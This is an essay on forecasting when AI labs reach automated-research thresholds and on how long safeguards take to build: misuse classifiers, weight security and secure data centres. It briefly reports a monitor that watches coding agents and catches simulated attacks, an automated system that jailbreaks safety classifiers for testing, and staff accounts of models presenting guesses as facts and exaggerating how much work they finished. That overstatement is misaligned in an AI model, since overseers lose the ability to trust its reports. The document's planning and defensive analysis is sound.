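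Task length is closer to a capability threshold than an index score is, because it describes work a person would recognise. OpenAI defines an intern partly by task length, and Anthropic's old warning sign was also based on task length, using software tasks of two to eight hours. But a model that succeeds half the time is a poor substitute for a colleague, and researchers can time and grade only tasks with a clear result. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and found it strongest where feedback was plentiful and objective. METR thinks much AI research has sparse, expensive feedback and depends more on judgment, and it rated the model's judgment below expert level.

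Evaluators also struggle to supply long tasks for testing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on other evidence, METR still thought the model was roughly on trend and likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

**Effective compute.** A lab knows its own plans for buying chips and running training, so it can put dates on increases in compute more easily than on new abilities. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy lasts about ten months. Anthropic found it could not confidently predict ability from compute, so that is the weak step in the forecast.

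All three methods assume that progress continues at a steady pace, but automated AI R&D, the ability the lab is forecasting, would change that pace. If the pace doubled, the ten-month margin would last five months, and every later milestone on the same trend line would arrive in half the forecast time.

### A threshold that is hard to date

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D shows how much a forecast depends on definitions. The company says its models would cross it if they could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

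The acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate takes much more than it sounds. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Double the rate of progress therefore means growth of 81-fold in a single year, since

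growth at double the rate = (normal yearly growth)².

If the supply of chips still grows only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. METR suspects they overestimated. Anthropic calculated that even a fourfold gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress on its own.

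The assessment of Mythos Preview also showed how hard it is to recognise a doubling. Anthropic split the history of its index into an earlier and a later period and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where it made the split, with most of the range above 2. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Staff who had made the main advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic also noted that the slope up to a new model reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show how much the new one will speed up its successors.

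These are reasonable arguments, but outsiders could not check the most important one because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. The index could not settle the matter at the time, and Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have begun but it was too early to tell. By September Anthropic had scores for three later models, which rose at about the old rate from a higher starting point. It took this as evidence that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. Waiting for such confirmation is risky, because if the doubling is real, six months of waiting brings a year's worth of normal progress.

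Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since introducing the current approach in February 2026. On 2 April it revised how it would judge whether models had crossed it, calling the changes mostly clarifications but acknowledging that some were substantive. On 8 July it decided not to count a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but measured progress is unchanged. Anthropic's reason was that the trend may stay level if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up. It said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define.

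The July ruling is defensible, but it can only delay the crossing, since it excludes a case that someone might have counted before. Anyone tracking the early-2027 date therefore needs to know which wording it refers to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz expects labs to keep adjusting in both directions. He thinks a lab will change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but falls short on paper.

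The same Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic worries most about effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the ordinary rate of ninefold a year, that growth would take between three and ten and a half years. The warning comes when two years of progress happen in one, which is well short of the worst case but quite close to the milder end of the scenario.

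### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when the newest models pass it so easily that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Anthropic used its automated research tasks to rule out danger, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research much. Passing them did not prove that a model had those skills, so the tests stopped being informative once every new model passed.

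Mythos Preview had reached that point by April 2026. In one task, models speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. It passed the eight-hour mark on every task and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had a 40-hour mark. By September Anthropic had stopped running the suite on new models.

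According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. It also reported early signs of acceleration.

In Anthropic's replacement, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores leave some room to measure improvement, but they are too erratic to predict when a model will reach 85%. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, and Model 2 was 12.5 points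 ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index. The 85% mark is another test that can only rule danger out, since a model could reach it and still fall short of the staff in other ways.

Anthropic relies mostly on its own staff's observations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case in February rested largely on a survey of 16 staff. In April it surveyed 18, of whom one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision by qualitative judgment. Staff who use a model every day notice things that tests miss, such as its habits of presenting guesses as facts and exaggerating how much it has finished. But their impressions don't provide a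 trend to extrapolate, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

Anthropic also tracks the overall speed of its research, but warns that these indicators lag and would not easily show a very recent acceleration. It has kept many of its leading indicators out of the public report, so outsiders trying to estimate when the threshold is reached must rely on occasional judgments by people with better access. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, though METR was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was less satisfied with Anthropic's own account of the threshold that month, and headed his discussion of it "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

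### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on general questions) and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

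Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

These results are a reason to take labs' own dates seriously and to treat later dates from outside forecasters with some suspicion. They are weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because labs have redefined the thresholds for those as they went, whereas revenue and test scores are easy to check. The results also cover a single eighteen-month stretch of unusually fast progress, in which a forecaster who always guessed high would have done well.

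The Epoch index has also risen faster than its earlier trend. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later, so the jump is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model. Anyone who had scheduled a safeguard by extending the old trend would have had about four months less to prepare it. But Mythos Preview had also looked like the start of a new trend, and the next few models returned to the old one.

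A lab's own leaders can give different accounts of its speed, as Google DeepMind's have. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November.

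Both accounts could be true. AI may be contributing a great deal while ordinary progress gets harder, so the index stays on a straight line. Anthropic excluded this case in July, but it matches what the company reports about itself. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Yet in September Anthropic said AI was helping to maintain its rate of progress and saw no clear sign of a dramatic increase. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to when the threshold will be reached.

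Alternatively, Google DeepMind's progress may have sped up between October and late November, or its index may have been too coarse to register the change. Publishing the scores of later models alongside the computing power that went into them would help distinguish these explanations. If progress rose faster than compute and staffing could explain, Kavukcuoglu's remark would be an early warning, and dates based on the steady October line would be too late.

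## How long safeguards take to build

To schedule a safeguard, a lab needs to know how long it takes to build as well as when the dangerous ability may arrive. Build times range from weeks for changing a setting to years for a data centre that could keep out the world's best-equipped intelligence services. The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, because it publishes the dates on which it sets and meets its safety goals. The figures for the slowest safeguards are specialists' estimates of work that has not been done yet.

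| Safeguard | Rough lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software rules and settings | Weeks | Estimate from the kind of work involved |
| Misuse classifiers and monitoring | 6 to 10 months | Related projects and goals at Anthropic |
| Hardening a whole company | 14 months or more | Anthropic's goal for July 2027 |
| Isolated networks and secure data centres | 2 to 5 years | Specialists' estimates and targets |

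### Software, classifiers and monitoring

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes ten controls that protect the company's model weights. Some are little more than settings. For example, staff with powerful accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved networks even if the password is right. An engineer could probably write such a rule in a day, but finding the legitimate work that it breaks would take weeks.

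Another of the ten is a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the cap were 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 58 days to copy out 5 terabytes of model weights, so the security team would have time to notice.

A cap like this takes longer to build if it has to stop a stronger attacker. A software cap may be enough against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency might be able to tamper with the software, so at SL4 RAND requires hardware that enforces the cap. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection that would hold even if the other security measures failed. A lab therefore can't estimate a lead time for limits on copying the weights until it has decided which attackers they should stop.

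Misuse classifiers take months to build because staff have to train them, attack them and retrain them. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, went live twenty months after the company first specified ASL-3, but that gap is a poor measure of building time because no model needed the protections for much of it.

Two smaller projects give a cleaner measure of build time, although neither produced a classifier. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic allowed ten and a half months, with only moderate confidence of success because this was a research problem, and finished in seven and a half. The other project, a prototype that checks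 whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, took six months. Such a check would expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model.

Monitoring can start long before it is finished. In February, Anthropic was using an AI supervisor to check for harmful actions by the coding agents its staff use. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor checked at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In an early test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks.

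Anthropic had a working monitor that had done well in tests but did not yet cover everything. It plans to have central records that it can search with AI by January 2027, about ten months after it first published its roadmap. A lab will underestimate the lead time if it treats a safeguard as finished once the first version works.

### Hardening a whole company

Hardening a company's systems means closing many small gaps. RAND found that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since a thief who can't break in over the network may be able to bribe an employee or find a forgotten copy of the weights. The work therefore has to involve nearly every team.

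Anthropic has a list of such improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. The goal already existed in early May 2026, when the company moved resources to it from a study of isolated networks, so the work will take at least fourteen months. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list, because it was expanding its own data centres and using more machines that it controls directly. Long projects tend to grow like this, and a lead time estimated from the original list would have left out the new work.

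### What each RAND level demands

RAND's benchmarks for the security levels are lists of measures, not timetables, but the measures show where the time goes.

| Level | Independent layers of security | Main new demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | Few people with access to the weights; software that makes copying hard; attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | 4 | Critical protections in hardware; isolated storage for weights; a security team experienced with state attackers |
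| SL5 | 8 | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; formally verified hardware; suppliers of extreme reliability |

A lab can meet most SL3 requirements with known techniques, so its pace probably depends on how quickly it can hire experienced people and how much inconvenience its researchers will accept. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

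At SL4 the lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. One important measure is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted wherever the rest of the machine could read them. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step. They thought it was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

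Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the machine's main processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers did not design commercial products to withstand physical attack. The hardware had improved, but a lab that expected it to be ready within a year or so would have been wrong.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the measures. The difficulty was more in engineering than in basic science, because RAND had left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. But several of the products on the list still had to be developed.

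RAND generally advises labs to get one level working well before investing in the next. But if a lab has to move up several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to start the higher-level measures that take longest to build while still working on the lower levels. This exception applies to the leading labs if their forecasts for automated research are roughly right.

Labs were still far from the highest security levels. Thiergart (2025), head of the SL5 Task Force, estimated informally in the talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In February 2026, Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections were not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

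### Later estimates for SL5

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the longest estimate, up to five years of research and development. In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force's mission was to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. He thought the work needed to happen in one or two, and that it was starting about three years late. The task force's 2026 draft standard sets a target of 2028 or 2029.

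Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a government programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank IFP. The programme would need coordination across agencies over two to three years. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

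Most of these figures are targets, so they are more likely to be too short than too long. The five-year figure is closer to a prediction, but the post is a summary and doesn't break it down by task. A cautious planner would put three years at the optimistic end of the range.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, gives a much more hopeful assessment. It sets out a design for SL5 sites that RAND thinks builders could start on now with proven technology. The sites would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction.

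This does not overturn the 2024 verdict, because the new design has a narrower purpose. The sites would run trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for many other uses. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so although the technology exists today, no such site is ready for a lab to use.

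An earlier design exercise led to similar choices. The slides of *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describe a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking and very few people present. The exercise suggested that, from a security practitioner's point of view, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside".

Fixed software would seriously hinder a lab that is automating its own research, because its researchers and models change code all day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore divide the isolated network in two. The weights sit in small enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write code interactively there. AI models can run experiments more freely on confined machines in the surrounding network. This is probably harder and slower to build than a site with fixed software and few connections, so a lab might reach SL5 for running a model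 well before it does for developing the next one.

A small site for finished models would still be useful to a lab whose forecast was wrong. Nevo suggests using the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need much stronger protection. A lab could move the weights there while it finished the rest of its security, but only if the site already existed.

### Decisions that have to come early

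A lab can't add the slowest parts of SL5 at the end. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore covers only requirements with long lead times, and it identifies several decisions that a lab has to take years ahead:

- **Chips.** Protections against theft have to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished plans to the factory. Hardware security features take years to develop, and a lab that waits until the chips are on sale has lost its chance to influence them.
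- **Buildings.** The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area have to form one continuous barrier, with shielding against the radio signals that computers give off. Machines that process the most sensitive weights also need racks that cut those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Builders should include as much of the shielding as they can during construction.
- **Location.** Each weight enclave has to fit inside one building. Transfers between enclaves that exceed the data limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites.
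- **Staff.** Only people with the highest of five levels of clearance may enter the protected areas unescorted, and always in pairs. A lab needs a vetting system and enough cleared people before it can run the site at all.

The task force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. This splits the lead time into years of preparation and a short final stage. A lab that already has the right chips, building and staff can leave the final decision until six months before the danger arrives. A lab without them needs longer because it still has to prepare. Preparing early costs money even if the lab never needs SL5, but it doesn't commit the lab to working under SL5 restrictions.

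Nobody can calculate how long it will take to develop reliable screening for training data. Attackers can hide harmful material in the outside data that a lab uses for training, and Thiergart and colleagues want labs to screen all of it. But they consider reliable detection an open research problem and do not know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A lab can schedule construction of the isolated storage area where data waits for inspection, but not the discovery of an inspection method that works against the best attackers.

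### Anthropic's moonshot projects

In February 2026 Anthropic listed seven candidates for "moonshot" projects, ambitious attempts to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. They included a vetting programme for staff in high-risk roles and a system that would let even the company's own researchers use models without accessing the raw weights. For each project it chose, Anthropic wanted to answer the main open questions within six months. It had started two projects by 2 April.

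The first study was a very small mock-up of Anthropic's research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few controlled routes for remote access. Engineers would list the components needed, estimate costs and timelines, and measure how much the restrictions slowed people down. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it doubted it would have isolated networks within one to two years, and hoped that finishing the study would give it a better-grounded view.

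On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project. It had built the prototypes, run workloads in them to test how much using them would reduce productivity, examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to run in isolation, and listed the controls it needed. It had put other work ahead of physical security.

In the update, Anthropic did not give a build time for the full system, which is the number that would matter most for scheduling. It also gave no figure for lost productivity, and it neither repeated nor withdrew its doubt from May. It did say that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". RAND's August design is also for running trained models, not for developing new ones. The prototypes are evidence that the software side is workable, but outsiders can learn little from them about buildings, which are likely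 to take longer.

The other moonshot was the check on where outputs come from. While building it, engineers began attaching digital signatures to all the company's internal model traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The project needed no new buildings or chips, which probably helps explain how it went from plan to live use in six months.

### What sets the pace

**Hiring and vetting** are slow because people with the right experience are scarce. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software flaws itself. Existing staff need vetting too. Thiergart considers American government clearance too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign citizens in technical jobs that would be hard to refill. A weakness of the task force's private alternative is that companies can't see the records that a government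 can.

**Suppliers** control the dates for chips and buildings, and they need to know what to build. IAPS, a think tank, drew on 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. People were still discussing the basics in July 2026, when the agenda for a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for a data centre standard.

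**Lost productivity** gives managers a reason to wait until the danger feels close before building a safeguard, even if the lab already knows how. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Keeping research methods secret may be even more disruptive than guarding weights. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND found that protection against the most capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might require "years of preparation".

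Construction delays are also expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre and found that opening a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or over $40 million for each month of delay. The model covers delays of any kind, not just those caused by security work, but it suggests why a company would rather open an ordinary data centre now than wait for a shielded one, and why including the shielding in the first plans saves money.

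Government may have to provide things that a lab can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting might require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority. Nevo doubts that anyone will build a highly secure AI data centre in the United States without government support, and proposes that the government own the full-scale sites. Although a lab can shorten some tasks by spending more, it has no control over when a legislature acts.

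The cost of all this is still uncertain, so IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to test whether secure sites for running models are feasible and what they would cost. MATS, a research training programme, says Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. Results from either project would be better evidence than the present estimates, particularly if they included how long each stage took.

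### Whether AI can shorten the work

Anthropic's jailbreak-finding system is the best evidence that AI can speed up safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Staff have to test a classifier after each round of training, so faster tests shorten every round.

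AI can also find flaws in ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the latest agents can identify new vulnerabilities on their own, and that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skill. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that if defenders coordinate well enough, AI can let them detect weaknesses, assess them and repair the damage at machine speed.

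But attackers can use the same models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours now, a roughly 700-fold drop. If those figures are right, a defence that was adequate when a lab planned it might be too weak by the time the lab finishes it.

Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because defenders need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they change critical systems. Yet the share of companies with AI-powered security management rose from 17% to 55% in fifteen months, according to figures Nevo cites. Defenders are clearly adopting AI, but these figures don't refute Nevo's expectation, because buying a product is easier than letting it alter critical systems.

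How much time AI saves depends on whether it speeds up the slowest task. In one hypothetical project, a misuse classifier needs two months of training, three months of attacks by testers and one month to roll out, or six months in total. If AI cuts the attacks to a week, the project takes a little over three months. In a second hypothetical project, a secure data centre needs 30 months for chips, 24 for the building, 12 for vetting and 10 for software, all in parallel. Three months of testing follow, for a total of 33 months. If AI halves the software work, it saves no time, because the chips still take 30 months.

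AI might eventually help with the chips as well, for example by speeding up the proofs that a hardware design is correct, which RAND requires for key components at SL5. But people would still have to manufacture the chips and construct the building. On present evidence, a lab can reasonably plan for faster classifier testing, but it should not shorten its estimate for an isolated data centre until AI has sped up one of the slow physical steps.

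## Working back from a forecast to a start date

A lab can estimate the latest start date for a safeguard by subtracting the safeguard's lead time from the forecast time until the dangerous ability arrives. If the ability is forecast to arrive in 18 months and the safeguard takes 12, the lab has six months to spare. Because both numbers are uncertain, a lab that waits the full six months will be late about half the time.

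### The scheduling rule

Let T be the date the ability arrives, L the lead time and s the start date, all in months, with today as zero. The safeguard is late if s + L comes after T. The lab decides how large a chance of lateness it will accept, and then picks the latest start date for which

P(s + L > T) ≤ accepted limit.

The slack, T − L, is the longest the lab could wait and still finish on time. If the lab accepts a 10% chance of being late, it should start at the 10th percentile of the slack.

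In an invented example, a lab's forecasters put the median arrival date 18 months away, with a 10% chance that the ability arrives within 6 months. Its engineers give the safeguard a median lead time of 12 months, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 18 months. For now, the example assumes that both estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent, so knowing the error in one wouldn't help the lab predict the error in the other.

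1. The median slack is 18 − 12 = 6 months. A lab that starts in month 6 has a 50% chance of being late.
2. The early date for the ability is 12 months from its median, and the slow case for the safeguard is 6 months from its median. For independent normal estimates, these distances combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle: √(12² + 6²) = 13.4 months.
3. The 10th percentile of the slack is therefore 6 − 13.4 = −7.4. The lab needed to start about seven months ago.
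4. To find the risk of starting today, divide 13.4 by 1.28, the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 10% point. The slack has a standard deviation of 10.5 months. Today is 6 ÷ 10.5 = 0.57 standard deviations below the median slack, which gives a 28% chance of being late.

| Start date | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| Month 6 | 50% |
| Month 3 | 39% |
| Today | 28% |
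| 7.4 months ago | 10% |
| 12 months ago | 4% |

Each further month of waiting adds three or four percentage points to the risk. The last row uses the pessimistic figure for both estimates (6 − 18 = −12). This is stricter than a 10% limit, because it is unlikely that the ability comes very early and the safeguard also runs very late.

The calculation can help the lab decide which estimate to improve. If the lab halved its uncertainty about the ability, so that the early date was 6 months before the median, the 10% start date would move from 7.4 months ago to 2.5 months ago. Halving the uncertainty about the safeguard instead would make the start date only one month later.

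Real forecasts are usually lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo sees only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. The forecast also implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If a lab began work on a three-year safeguard in March 2026, when Ord wrote, it would finish in March 2029. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the safeguard would have at least a 28% chance of being late, even though his median is about a year after the finish date.

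A long tail of late dates gives a cautious lab no extra time. Suppose the lab in the example keeps the same medians and pessimistic figures but uses skewed (lognormal) curves, so that the ability has a 10% chance of taking more than 54 months. Starting today would then be too late 33% of the time, and to keep that chance to 10%, the lab would still need to have started about seven months ago.

A safeguard with several parts needs an earlier start, because it works only when the last part is ready. If each of five independent parts has a 90% chance of being ready by a given day, the chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a 90% chance that all five are ready, each part needs about a 98% chance.

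### How long a margin in compute lasts

A lab that measures its safety margin in effective compute has to convert it into months before it can compare it with a lead time. The formula is

months = 12 × ln(margin) ÷ ln(growth per year),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses the ordinary growth rate in Anthropic's illustration, ninefold a year, and the rate it gives for doubled progress, 81-fold.

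| Effective compute | Time at 9× a year | Time at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6× (Anthropic's 2023 safety margin) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4× (its testing interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5× (headroom guaranteed after a late test) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The last row matters most to a lab that starts building only when a model passes its warning test. In the worst case, it would have about two months to build a safeguard that takes a year. To guarantee enough time, the margin has to cover a whole testing interval plus all the growth during the lead time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and the lab tests at every fourfold increase, a safeguard that takes a year to build needs a margin of 4 × 9 = 36. One that takes three years needs 4 × 9³, or almost 3,000. A model with a three-thousandth of the effective compute would be several generations old, and nobody could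 design a test on it that gave reliable warning of the dangerous ability.

These conversions also depend on the growth rate of effective compute, which is poorly known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The gain from better algorithms, the other factor, is much harder to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* ends with a personal estimate of about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

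If we multiply that range by Epoch's fivefold growth in compute, a sixfold margin lasts three to nine months. This is only a rough illustration, because the MIRI estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly compute requirements fall for a level that others have already reached. A leading lab's own algorithms may improve more slowly. Even so, a lab can't measure its margin precisely enough to quote a single figure such as "ten months".

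Faster AI progress raises the risk most when construction sets the lead time. Suppose progress doubles in speed, so the median arrival date in the original example falls from 18 months to 9 and the early date from 6 months to 3. If AI also halves the lead time, all the times halve, and the risk that the capability arrives before a safeguard started today is ready stays at 28%. If the lead time stays at 12 months because the lab is waiting for a building, that risk rises to 67%.

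For example, Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, the largest scale now in use, in about 2.1 years. Over two years, effective compute grows 81-fold at the ordinary rate and more than 6,500-fold at double that rate.

### When the two dates are linked

The example assumed that T and L were independent, but the same event often affects both. A chip shortage would delay both large training runs and secure data centres. AI that speeds up research may also speed up work on software safeguards. In these cases T and L are positively correlated, so the later an ability arrives, the longer its safeguard tends to take.

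The date a model gains the ability and the date the safeguard is ready can also be negatively correlated. If a rival is about to release a better model, managers may move engineers from security to training, which brings the ability forward and delays the safeguard.

To include correlation, replace the triangle formula with

distance = √(12² + 6² − 2 × r × 12 × 6),

where r is the correlation, from −1 to 1.

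| Correlation | Chance of being late if the lab starts today | Start needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 4.4 months ago |
| 0 | 28% | 7.4 months ago |
| −0.5 | 31% | 9.9 months ago |

A lab that expects a race should therefore plan for the bottom row. It could also protect the safeguard team's staff and budget in advance, which would weaken the link and gain up to two and a half months.

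### The costs of starting early and late

The 10% limit in the example was arbitrary. A lab can instead set a limit by weighing the drawbacks of being early against those of being late, as factories have long done in their scheduling. Yano (1987) calculated planned lead times for production stages of unpredictable length by minimising the combined cost of storing goods finished too soon and delivering late. *Generalized newsboy model to compute the optimal planned lead times* (2002) applies similar reasoning to products assembled from several parts. The title refers to the problem of a newsboy who must decide how many papers to buy before he knows how many he can sell.

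Suppose each month of having the safeguard too early costs E, and each month of lateness costs D. Starting one month sooner saves D if the safeguard would have been late and wastes E if it would have been early. The best start date is where these balance, which happens when

chance of being late = E ÷ (E + D).

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Acceptable chance of being late | Start date in the example |
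|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Month 6 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 1 month ago |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 7 months ago |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 18 months ago |

Planning on the medians therefore makes sense only if being late is no worse than being early, which few people would accept for a safeguard against catastrophe. The last row is less reliable than the others because a 1% limit depends on the far edges of both estimates, and nobody has good evidence about those. The bell curve in the example even allows a 3% chance that the ability has already arrived.

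The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily with each month of lateness, which may not be true for stolen weights, since a thief needs to succeed only once. Factories also have an advantage over labs, because Yano's customers name a due date.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, concludes that security and safety policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous ability that arrives before anyone is prepared would be far worse than evaluation infrastructure built too soon. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also supports starting early. In its theoretical model of testing, the longer developers delay building a good set of tests, the more they have to invest in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger, and the less likely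 they are to guess correctly which tests to invest in.

But early work can be wasted. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

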